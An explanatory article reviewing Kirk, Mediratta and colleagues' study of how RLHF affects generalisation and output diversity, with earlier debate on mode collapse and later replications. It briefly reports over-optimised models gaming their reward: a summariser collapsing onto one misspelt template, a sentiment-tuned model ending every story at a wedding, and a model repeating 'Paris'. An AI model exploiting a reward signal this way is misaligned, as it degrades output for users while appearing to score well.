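# The Kirk–Mediratta finding on RLHF and output diversity, and how it has held up

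## What was known about RLHF and mode collapse before the paper?

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported that language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) do better on unfamiliar inputs than models trained only on demonstrations, but give much less varied outputs.

RLHF is one of the methods companies use to turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A loss of variety matters when someone wants many different outputs from one model, as in story writing or red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. When the paper came out in October 2023, people had been arguing for about a year over whether RLHF makes models repetitive, mostly in forum posts and mostly about OpenAI models whose training they could only guess at.

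### The training stages

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a given text. To generate text, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because each draw is random, the same opening can lead to very different continuations.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on inputs paired with good outputs, such as Reddit posts paired with summaries. Good outputs take time to write, and people can often compare two outputs faster than they can write one. Developers therefore collect human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which takes an input and an output and returns a single number for how good the output is.

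RLHF starts from the SFT model. The model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Pushed too far, this produces strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Kirk and colleagues used the standard objective:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

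Here x is the input, y is the output, r is the reward model's score, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the SFT model it started from. The objective is the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over outputs sampled from π, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

Suppose the SFT model picks evenly among four summaries of a post, and training produces a model that always gives the first. The divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.05, the value in the paper, the penalty is about 0.07. Always giving the first summary therefore beats the even spread if that summary scores more than 0.07 above the average of the four. Whether 0.07 is a lot depends on the scale of the scores, but the penalty clearly allows a model's outputs to become less diverse.

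Best-of-N (BoN) draws N outputs from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without any reinforcement learning. Comparing it with RLHF helps to show whether an effect comes from the reward model or from the way RLHF optimises against it.

Two other methods appear in later work on diversity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with checks a computer can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

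### janus's post and its correction

"Mode collapse" was already a familiar problem with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that can end up producing only a few kinds of picture. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a researcher who writes as janus applied the term to language models that concentrate on a few outputs or one style where many would be acceptable. Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus then worked, published the post on 8 November 2022. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

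janus mainly compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. One test asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a pronounced peak at 97. Other wordings could move the peak, usually to 33 or 42, and the top number typically took somewhere between 10 and 70 per cent of the probability. People are bad at picking random numbers too, and a model that imitates people might reproduce that, so janus also tried prompts in which somebody reports the roll of a fair die. The highest number then came out on top. A prompt that imitated a session in the programming language Python did give a fairly flat distribution, so the model could still produce one in the right setting.

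janus also tested how answers end by asking text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real at temperature 0, a setting that removes randomness by always picking the most likely token. The model began by saying there was no one answer and ended by leaving the question to the individual. janus then changed the text partway through and let the model continue from there. In one case, the new text suggested that people who believe in bugs mistake shadows for substance. The continuation addressed this, then ended with the original closing sentence, word for word. janus called these recurring endings "attractors" and had found nothing like them in the base model. The model did not always return to them, and after one further change it concluded that bugs are probably real.

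janus tried to make the output more varied by raising the temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, without passing through a stage where it was both varied and sensible. So the change in the model was more complicated than a simple sharpening of the base model's probabilities.

These examples were hand-picked, and at least one looked worse than it was. A reader who reran the bugs question found that the model started the "no simple answer" template about 36 per cent of the time and plainly said that bugs are real about half the time. That is still a narrow range for open-ended text, but much of the narrowness comes from the model answering correctly.

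The larger problem was that the post attributed the behaviour to RLHF, which OpenAI had not used to train text-davinci-002. janus corrected this on 19 November, eleven days after the original post, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. OpenAI then released a description of its models, which listed text-davinci-002 as trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations that people wrote and on model outputs that labellers had rated seven out of seven.

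So the best-known evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse was evidence about a form of SFT. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, depending on which models produced the highly rated outputs used for SFT. A commenter on the correction had asked Jan Leike of OpenAI where those outputs came from, and Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those were RLHF models, SFT may have copied their lack of diversity. Another commenter pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could settle the question with OpenAI's models, and that researchers would have to train their own, by different methods and on known data.

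janus's post did contain two cases that involved optimisation against a reward model. In one, OpenAI researchers had pushed a summarisation model too far, and it wrote nearly every summary to the same template, complete with misspellings such as "postponees". The other was an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the originators of RLHF. OpenAI had accidentally over-trained a model against a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever story it started from, it ended up describing a wedding party. Both models were failures by their makers' own standards, so they say little about RLHF at ordinary strength.

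A model that keeps answering 97 to one question lacks per-input diversity, which is variation among outputs for the same input. A model that turns every story into a wedding party lacks across-input diversity, which is variation among outputs for different inputs. The distinction matters for measurement because either kind of diversity can fall without the other.

### The 2023 reply

In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, followed up on the correction by testing text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The post compared it with text-davinci-002 and their shared base model, code-davinci-002, by measuring the entropy of each model's next-token predictions. Entropy is higher when a model spreads probability over more tokens.

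The peak at 97 did not appear in the RLHF model on janus's first random-number prompt. The base model had the lowest entropy of the three models on another prompt, and it was not consistently the most varied across the four prompts. The post also revisited a story from janus's collection in which the narrator talks to a Google employee about a chatbot's legal rights and keeps walking out early. janus had taken this as a sign of collapse in text-davinci-002. But davinci, which had no instruction tuning, ended the story with somebody leaving in six of ten attempts, and three of the other four repeated endlessly.

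The post also offered an explanation. The KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to the model it started from, which limits how far its entropy can drop, and ordinary SFT has no such penalty. This is correct, but the limit may be very loose, as the post acknowledged. With a small β, entropy can fall a long way if one output scores clearly better than the rest. And if the SFT model is already narrow, keeping the RLHF model close to it doesn't restore the diversity that SFT removed.

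The post's evidence was thin. The entropy tests covered a handful of prompts, all about random numbers. On the prompt where the base model had the lowest entropy, text-davinci-002 did not seem to be answering with numbers from 0 to 100, which weakens the comparison. The post originally used davinci as the base model, until commenters pointed out that it was the wrong one. The story test ran at temperature 0.3, which makes most models more repetitive. The post acknowledged much of this, along with the fact that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed an RLHF model with lower entropy on some tasks and that over-trained RLHF models have low entropy. It did establish that janus's number example did not carry over to an actual RLHF model, but this is a much narrower result than its title suggests.

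A commenter raised a more basic objection to the measure itself. The entropy of one token measures how many ways the next word could go, not where the text ends up. In the wedding stories, the model might have plenty of plausible next words at each step, so its token entropy could look normal even though every story arrives at the same party. The commenter compared this to a grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent, who may have many good moves that all lead to a win. The commenter suggested comparing whole samples instead, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.

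The same commenter complained that, in their experience, text-davinci-003 produced greeting-card verse whatever the instructions, while text-davinci-002 switched topics and poetic forms easily. This is one person's impression, but it suggests the opposite of the entropy figures and concerns the kind of sameness that users notice.

One of the post's writers replied that they had not meant to dismiss the mode-collapse results. They had already tried an OpenAI embedding model and given up on it because it put similar completions far apart. The informal debate therefore produced a reasonable idea of what to measure, but no working way to measure it. Kirk and colleagues later included sentence embeddings among their metrics.

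### Whether collapse is a fault at all

While some people argued about whether RLHF narrows a model, others argued about whether anyone should mind.

In 2022, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley gave a theoretical reason to worry about mode collapse. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the model's outputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Shifting probability from any output to a higher-scoring one raises that average, so the optimum is a model that always writes the single highest-scoring text, or any mix of texts that tie for first place. This is true even with a perfect reward model and enough exploration during training.

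They illustrated this with a 2021 experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that rewarded a model whenever its text contained the word "Paris". Many different sentences would have qualified, and repeating the word earned no extra reward, but the model still learned to mention Paris as often as possible.

Korbak and his co-authors argued that the problem comes from treating a language model as a policy, a rule for choosing the best action, when it is also a model of a whole range of texts. In their view, the KL penalty fixes this by changing the target from one best text to a reweighted version of the original model's distribution.

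One commenter questioned whether mode collapse is bad in itself. They accepted that collapse onto a bad output is bad, and that collapse during training can stop a model from discovering better outputs. But if a text is the best one, they saw no reason to want the model to write anything else. They argued that anyone who values variety should write it into the objective, and called the KL penalty an optimisation hack.

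Christiano made a similar point in the discussion of janus's post, using the example of a user who asks whether something is true when the model gives it a probability of 80 per cent. A model that samples from its beliefs would say "Yes" 80 per cent of the time and "No" otherwise. According to Christiano, the intended behaviour is to say "Probably" every time. Always giving that answer is more useful, even though it removes all variety.

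He allowed for exceptions. Variety helps when a user picks a favourite from several drafts, or when software takes a majority vote over several attempts. A less capable model may also fail to learn to output "Probably" and instead output "Yes" every time, which hides its uncertainty.

Christiano also pointed out that the reward model scores one output at a time, so its score cannot depend on what else the language model tends to write. It therefore cannot penalise the language model for answering 97 every time, because each 97 is a good answer on its own. Christiano thought a model could still learn to randomise properly in the limit, but that this might take orders of magnitude more human labels. His critics could agree that a standard reward model has no term that rewards variety. How much this matters depends on whether the user wants one good answer or a range of them.

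### The earlier measurements

Kirk and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Khalifa and colleagues (2021) and Perez and colleagues (2022), which found that RLHF fine-tuning made outputs less diverse in specific settings. Both used self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs overlap by counting the short word sequences they share. A high score means that the outputs repeat the same phrases.

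Self-BLEU compares whole outputs, unlike the entropy of a single token, but it only measures differences in wording. Two summaries that make the same point in different words would count as diverse, so it can miss the sameness of meaning that the commenter on the 2023 post described. The settings were also less common in practice than summarisation or instruction following. Neither study had compared the training stages across different tasks to find out how much of the narrowing came from SFT and how much from the reinforcement learning that followed.

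## What did Kirk, Mediratta and their co-authors measure and find?

Kirk and colleagues made that comparison on models they had trained themselves or whose training they knew in detail. They measured performance and diversity after SFT, after RLHF, and with best-of-N sampling.

Robert Kirk, of University College London, led the project, designed and ran most of the experiments, and wrote much of the paper. Ishita Mediratta, of Meta, helped program and run the RLHF training. Christoforos Nalmpantis and Eric Hambro wrote other parts of the code, Jelena Luketina helped with the instruction-following tests, and Edward Grefenstette and Roberta Raileanu advised. According to her website, Mediratta was an AI resident at Meta's FAIR lab in London, where she worked with Raileanu on how well reinforcement learning agents generalise.

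The authors last revised the paper on 19 February 2024, ahead of the ICLR machine-learning conference that May. The abstract of that version contains the same claims as the one in the conference proceedings.

### The models and the tests

The main results come from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The team also trained models from OPT, an older Meta family, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

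One task was summarisation, for which Kirk and colleagues ran SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected for an earlier project. They did the reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time. To save computation, they froze the first 80 per cent of each model's layers. In a small check on OPT, this reduced quality about as much as using the next smaller model.

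They tested the models they had trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. This measured out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, which is how well a model does on inputs of a different kind from its training inputs.

For the other task, following instructions, the team trained no models of its own and used the SFT, reward and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm, a research project on learning from human feedback that also built on LLaMA 7B. The familiar test inputs were new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. The two unfamiliar sets were AlpacaEval, which gathers instructions from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, which the team generated for this paper. Each request in Sequential Instructions contains several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance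 today.

The researchers used GPT-4 to choose the better of two outputs for each input, one from the model being tested and one a reference. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred its output. People wrote the reference summaries, and text-davinci-003 generated the reference answers to instructions. On older sets of summaries that people had compared, GPT-4 picked the human favourite 71.7 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5 per cent for news articles. Human labellers agree with one another about as often, at roughly 70 and 66 per cent.

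### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

RLHF did better than SFT on every test set, whether or not the inputs resembled the training data. Best-of-N with N = 16 did better than both on summarization but came second to RLHF on instruction following.

The abstract sums this up by saying that RLHF "generalises better" than SFT. This could mean that RLHF has better OOD performance, which the results support, or that it has a smaller generalisation gap, which is performance on familiar inputs minus performance on unfamiliar ones. For example, if one model wins 50 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 35 per cent on news, and another wins 40 and 25 per cent, the first is better on both, but both models have a gap of 15 points.

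In summarisation, all the methods did worse on news articles, by similar amounts. The gaps were also similar on AlpacaEval. RLHF had a clearly smaller gap only on Sequential Instructions, the harder of the two unfamiliar instruction sets. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs move further from the training data, which would help explain why it works well in chatbots, whose users make varied requests. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one test set.

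They also had GPT-4 compare the models' outputs directly. RLHF's win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 per cent between the familiar instructions and AlpacaEval, which they took as a sign that RLHF generalises better there too. In their conclusion they are more cautious, describing the results as mixed once performance on familiar inputs is taken into account, with RLHF similar to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts.

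The drop on news articles probably came from the SFT model, which wrote worse candidates when the input was a news article. Best-of-N, which samples from the SFT model, had the same gap. The reward model picked the human favourite 75.8 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6 per cent on news summaries, but people also agree less about news summaries, which may explain almost all of its lower accuracy on news.

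A small human check makes the summarisation result less certain. Two people compared SFT and RLHF summaries of 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles with the reference summaries, and GPT-4 judged the same summaries.

| Win rate against the reference | Reddit, RLHF | Reddit, SFT | News, RLHF | News, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

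GPT-4 preferred RLHF's summaries of the news articles to SFT's, while the human labellers rated the two methods equally on news and preferred RLHF on Reddit. RLHF's generalisation gap is half that of SFT according to GPT-4 (0.16 against 0.32), but nearly twice as large according to the labellers (0.18 against 0.10). Kirk and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and the labellers as good, and the two did agree on individual summaries 69 to 74 per cent of the time. The check used only 25 news articles, and GPT-4's preference for RLHF on them was based on six wins against two. That is too small a sample to overturn the main result, but the check does not confirm that people would prefer RLHF's summaries of unfamiliar material.

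For the OPT experiments, the team trained on part of the Reddit data and tested on the rest, splitting the posts by length, by sentiment, or by whether they came from the r/relationships forum. At the largest model size, best-of-N again scored highest, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of post. The gap between the two kinds also shrank more clearly for RLHF than for SFT as the models grew. However, the scores came from another reward model, trained on the full set of human comparisons that the experiment had split up. RLHF and best-of-N both select for outputs that a similar reward model scores highly, so this method may have biased the results towards them over SFT.

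Kirk and colleagues relay two possible explanations for RLHF's better performance but test neither. One comes from work on imitation learning, where systems that practise and get feedback on situations they reach themselves often generalise better than systems that copy demonstrations. RLHF resembles this kind of practice because the model trains on its own outputs. The other, suggested by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, is that SFT can train a model to assert things its existing knowledge doesn't support, while RLHF does not force it to.

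Mediratta's other ICLR paper that year, *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024), offers some indirect support for the idea about practice. The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels. Agents that learned by playing did better than agents that learned from a fixed set of recordings, even recordings of expert play. Among methods that used recordings, simple imitation, the counterpart of SFT, did best. Recordings from a wider range of levels improved performance on new levels, but a larger number of recordings did not. The comparison with language models is loose, since a game has an exact score and RLHF has only a learned one. The agents that played also did better on the training levels, so much of their advantage was higher performance overall, as with RLHF on summaries.

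### Three measures of diversity

For each model, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 test inputs at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then scored sets of outputs with three metrics that had all matched human judgements of diversity in an earlier study.

The distinct n-grams metric measures variety of wording. It counts the different n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) in the set, averaged over n from one to five. Short texts contain less repetition, so the team used a version that corrects for length.

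Sentence-BERT distance measures variety of content. The Sentence-BERT model turns each output into an embedding, and the metric is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between these embeddings. It can therefore detect similarities in meaning that self-BLEU misses.

The entailment metric measures what the authors call logical diversity. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of outputs scores higher when they contradict one another more and imply one another less. The team compared individual sentences from the outputs because they are closer to the NLI model's training data.

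If D is one of these metrics, Oᵢ is the set of 16 outputs for input i, and yᵢ is the first output in that set, then:

Per-input diversity = (1/500) · [D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O₅₀₀)]

Across-input diversity = D({y₁, y₂, …, y₅₀₀})

### The loss of diversity

RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity on the summarisation task. The table gives the scores for OPT, averaged over the three ways of splitting the Reddit data.

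| OPT size | Per-input n-grams: RLHF / SFT | Per-input Sentence-BERT: RLHF / SFT | Across-input Sentence-BERT: RLHF / SFT / best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15 / 0.81 | 0.15 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.73 / 0.72 |
| 350M | 0.15 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.73 / 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.15 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.73 / 0.71 |
| 2.7B | 0.16 / 0.80 | 0.13 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.74 / 0.71 |
| 6.7B | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.06 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.73 / 0.71 |

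Sixteen identical summaries would score roughly one sixteenth, or 0.06, because fifteen of them add no new n-grams. The largest OPT model scored 0.07, so it was writing almost the same summary of a given post every time. The SFT model it started from varied its wording nearly as much as the metric allows.

This is the most extreme case in the paper. Kirk and colleagues give the LLaMA scores only in charts, where per-input n-gram scores range from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 across methods. That is still a large drop, but the LLaMA model continued to produce different summaries of the same input. The team also did less tuning for the two largest OPT sizes. For several of those runs, they picked one learning rate in advance because trying more would have taken too much computation. They did not expect this to matter, since the learning rate had made little difference elsewhere.

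The entailment metric showed no meaningful difference between RLHF and SFT on LLaMA but a large one on OPT, where the per-input scores at 6.7B were −1.54 for RLHF and 0.06 for SFT. So variety of wording and content dropped in both families, but logical variety dropped only in OPT.

The loss of diversity across inputs was much smaller. For LLaMA, the Sentence-BERT scores of RLHF, SFT and best-of-N were all between roughly 0.75 and 0.77, with RLHF slightly below SFT. Kirk and colleagues connect this to janus's hypothesis that RLHF models fall into one style whatever the input, and believe it is the "first rigorous empirical demonstration of across-input mode collapse" from RLHF specifically. They add that the reward model cannot be the whole cause, because best-of-N used the same reward model on LLaMA and was at least about as diverse as SFT in wording and content.

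The OPT results make the evidence for across-input collapse look weaker. In the very small 125M model, RLHF clearly lowered across-input diversity, from 0.73 to 0.63 on Sentence-BERT and from 0.86 to 0.69 on n-grams. In the largest OPT model, at 6.7B, RLHF and SFT tied on all three metrics, and best-of-N was slightly less diverse than either. The across-input effect in LLaMA 7B was small. RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity at every size.

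All of these scores compare RLHF with SFT. The paper reports none for the base models, so it doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed, one of the questions left over from the confusion about text-davinci-002.

The diversity results also cover only summarisation. The team ran some initial tests on the instruction-following models and saw no meaningful difference. They suspected this was because the metrics suit short outputs, while answers to instructions are usually much longer and RLHF makes them longer still. Another possible reason is that AlpacaFarm's SFT model learned from outputs of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so it may have picked up some of that model's lower diversity before its own RLHF stage began. The team did not test either explanation.

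### A stronger KL penalty did not help

A heavier KL penalty should keep an RLHF model closer to the more diverse SFT model but reduce its reward somewhat. In the earlier example of a model choosing among four summaries, the penalty for always giving the same one is 0.07 when β is 0.05 and 1.39 when β is 1.

Kirk and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA summarisers with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. As they expected, performance generally fell as the penalty rose, but per-input diversity fell too.

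This is odd because, with a large enough β, the optimal policy under the objective is close to the SFT model and keeps its variety. The training evidently did not reach that policy. Kirk, Mediratta and their co-authors report the result without explaining it, and conclude that adjusting β does not trade performance for diversity. The sweep covered one model and one task, so the penalty might behave differently in another training set-up.

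### What the trade-off consists of

The abstract describes "a tradeoff in current LLM fine-tuning methods between generalisation and diversity". The summarisation results fit this description if generalisation means out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. RLHF models wrote better summaries of unfamiliar articles than SFT models did, as judged by GPT-4, but the RLHF summaries of any one input were less varied.

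If better generalisation means a smaller generalisation gap, Kirk, Mediratta and their co-authors did not observe it together with lower diversity on any single task, though RLHF may produce both. RLHF's gap was clearly smaller on Sequential Instructions, where they found no meaningful loss of diversity. Diversity fell on summarisation, where the gaps were about the same.

"Trade-off" also suggests that giving up some of one thing yields more of the other. The paper compares a few methods, and varying the KL penalty, the only setting the team changed to look for such an exchange, worsened both performance and diversity. The team says it is unclear whether the conflict is fundamental. They suspect that some limit exists but that current methods fall short of it. In that case, a better method could gain diversity without losing performance, or the reverse.

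Their appendix lists further limits. They have no theory of why RLHF has these effects, they tested few models and tasks, and they compared only three methods. Apart from the small check on GPT-4, they relied on automatic metrics, and nobody read the summaries to judge whether the lost variety was worth having.

### The practical advice

Kirk and colleagues recommend RLHF when a model will receive inputs far from its training data, as a chatbot does. They suggest that SFT may be preferable when users need many different outputs, as in story writing, red teaming, or generating many candidates and filtering them. Best-of-N suits tasks where judging an output is much easier than producing a good one. Their example is toxic text, which is probably easier to spot than to avoid writing. But best-of-N takes a lot of compute, since it generates 16 outputs for each answer, and it can only choose among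 outputs the SFT model can produce.

The advice about chatbots draws on a test of instruction following, which is close to what chatbots do. The advice about stories and red teaming has weaker support, because the diversity scores come from summaries of Reddit posts. Kirk, Mediratta and their co-authors did not test whether RLHF reduces the diversity of stories or red-teaming prompts as much as it did for summaries. They also note that variety matters less in a summarisation system than in a chatbot. A user may be content to get the same summary of a post every time.

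## Which of its findings held up in later tests?

Several later papers cite Kirk and colleagues for a broader result than the one they measured. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists their paper among studies that report that optimising models for reward makes their outputs less diverse and more repetitive, without tying the result to any task. But Kirk and colleagues found a large reduction in diversity only in summarisation, and no meaningful difference in instruction following.

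*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues, along with a study of essay writing by Padmakumar and He, as evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity relative to the base model. Kirk and colleagues did not test DPO and reported no diversity scores for base models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) correctly name the task as summarisation, but they also describe the loss as relative to base models.

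Each of these slips is small, but together they turn a finding about short summaries into a general rule. The choice of baseline matters most, because if an RLHF model is less varied than its base model, the whole difference could come from SFT rather than RLHF.

The citation "Kirk et al. (2024)" can also mislead, because it sometimes refers to Hannah Rose Kirk's paper on PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Karouzos and colleagues also cite that paper.

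### Diversity after each stage of training

O'Mahony and colleagues measured the training stages separately in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They found that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the spread of a model's next-token probabilities and the variety of its finished outputs. This fits the objection from the 2023 forum debate that a model can have many plausible next words and still produce similar outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as tracing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, which would agree with the 2023 result.

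On reasoning problems, SFT seems to reduce diversity more than reinforcement learning does. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), Dang and colleagues found that SFT raised the chance that a single attempt would be right but quickly lowered the chance that at least one of several attempts would be. The attempts converged on one line of reasoning and one answer, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse this. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can leave outputs either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

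Karouzos and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests, on 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3, a family of open models. All 13 have about 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model. Olmo's developers release a checkpoint after every stage of training, so outsiders can see at which stage diversity changes.

The Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider mix of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR.

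Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including the Reddit and CNN/Daily Mail datasets from the 2023 paper. They removed the Think models' reasoning so that they compared only the final answers. The table shows the average change in Sentence-BERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
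| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

Almost all of the Think models' loss of diversity came at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues found that making the models answer without reasoning first did not restore it, so the format of the answers was not the cause.

The 38 per cent for the Instruct line is a net loss, because its SFT stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity, and training on broader data then recovered some of it. Karouzos and colleagues take the difference between the two lines as evidence that the training data affects where the loss happens. This is probably right, but they acknowledge that retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects. The two lines also ended up with almost the same diversity.

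Kirk and colleagues could not have detected a loss like the one in the Think line, because they started measuring at the SFT model. The same approach applied to Olmo would show no overall loss from preference training and reinforcement learning in the Think models, which had 38 per cent of the base model's diversity both after SFT and at the end. In the Instruct line, it would show a fall of nearly half, from 62 to 34 per cent.

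None of this overturns the 2023 result, because no Olmo model went through the kind of RLHF that Kirk and colleagues tested. Olmo's reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards and has no KL penalty. DPO is the nearest equivalent, since it also learns from preferences. In the Instruct line, it reduced diversity most on summarisation, where Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect from RLHF, and on tasks that involve reasoning about code. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while Kirk and colleagues used 1, and a lower temperature may reduce diversity more in some models than in others.

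The RL-Zero models may have stayed diverse, at 93 per cent, partly because reinforcement learning changed them so little. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found more narrowing when they applied RLVR to a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems and scored them with the three kinds of metric from the 2023 paper. All three scores fell steadily during training. The model had practised on these problems, unlike those in Karouzos and colleagues' study. Narrowing was weaker on new problems, 22 per cent of which produced at most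 two clusters of similar reasoning, compared with 45 per cent of the practised ones. Wording also became less varied across different problems, which gives some support to the 2023 claim about across-input collapse, though this evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics.

### Different words, similar content

Wording and content both became less varied in the 2023 summaries, but in Olmo the wording became more varied while the content became less so. On a story-writing task, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the Sentence-BERT score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues saw the same pattern on other open-ended tasks. Some of the rise in wording variety may reflect the base model's low score, since base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures.

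In the reinforcement learning stage alone, wording became more uniform on nearly every task, which looks more like the 2023 result. In the Think line, however, content became slightly more varied at that stage.

Later work also found a loss of content diversity in instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues had seen no meaningful difference. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) returned to LLaMA 7B and the AlpacaFarm data and applied several preference methods, including RLHF with PPO. All of them except ORPO, which includes SFT in its own objective, gave lower Sentence-BERT diversity than SFT. When the team averaged Sentence-BERT with measures of wording and entailment, the methods scored about the same. This is the closest of these studies to a replication, and it suggests that the loss also occurs outside summarization but is easy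 to miss in longer answers.

### Diversity among good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, make the most serious challenge to the diversity finding. They argue that diversity should count only among outputs of adequate quality, because random text is extremely varied but useless. They call this effective semantic diversity.

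They tested the idea on code, where a computer can do the judging. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on every input. In its simplest form, the measure is:

Effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs written

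Suppose an SFT model and a preference-tuned model each write 32 programs. The SFT model writes 10 valid programs, all different, and scores 0.31 (10/32). The preference-tuned model writes 24 valid programs and scores higher, at 0.47 (15/32), even though nine of the 24 are repeats.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models scored higher on diversity overall than base and SFT models because they wrote many more valid programs. Among the valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did.

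Preference-tuned models also scored higher on creative writing. A language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and each pair's score was its two quality ratings multiplied by its dissimilarity. Two stories each rated 0.9 for quality, with a dissimilarity of 0.4, score 0.32, while two each rated 0.6, with a dissimilarity of 0.7, score 0.25, so higher quality can outweigh greater similarity. Before the adjustment for quality, the preference-tuned models' stories were more alike than the SFT models'.

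The comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning also provides little evidence about RLHF. Shypula and colleagues compared models only within the same training project, so they could use only the Tulu 3 models for this test, and Tulu 3's developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of Olmo's lost diversity came from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they compared the variety among all outputs with the variety among correct outputs. If training had only removed mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied as before. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers was:

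- less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems
- 38 per cent on MBPP, another set of programming problems
- 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics
- 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as format requirements

Karouzos and colleagues describe Shypula and colleagues as finding more diversity among high-quality outputs, but for code, Shypula and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies largely agree that training made good answers both more common and more alike.

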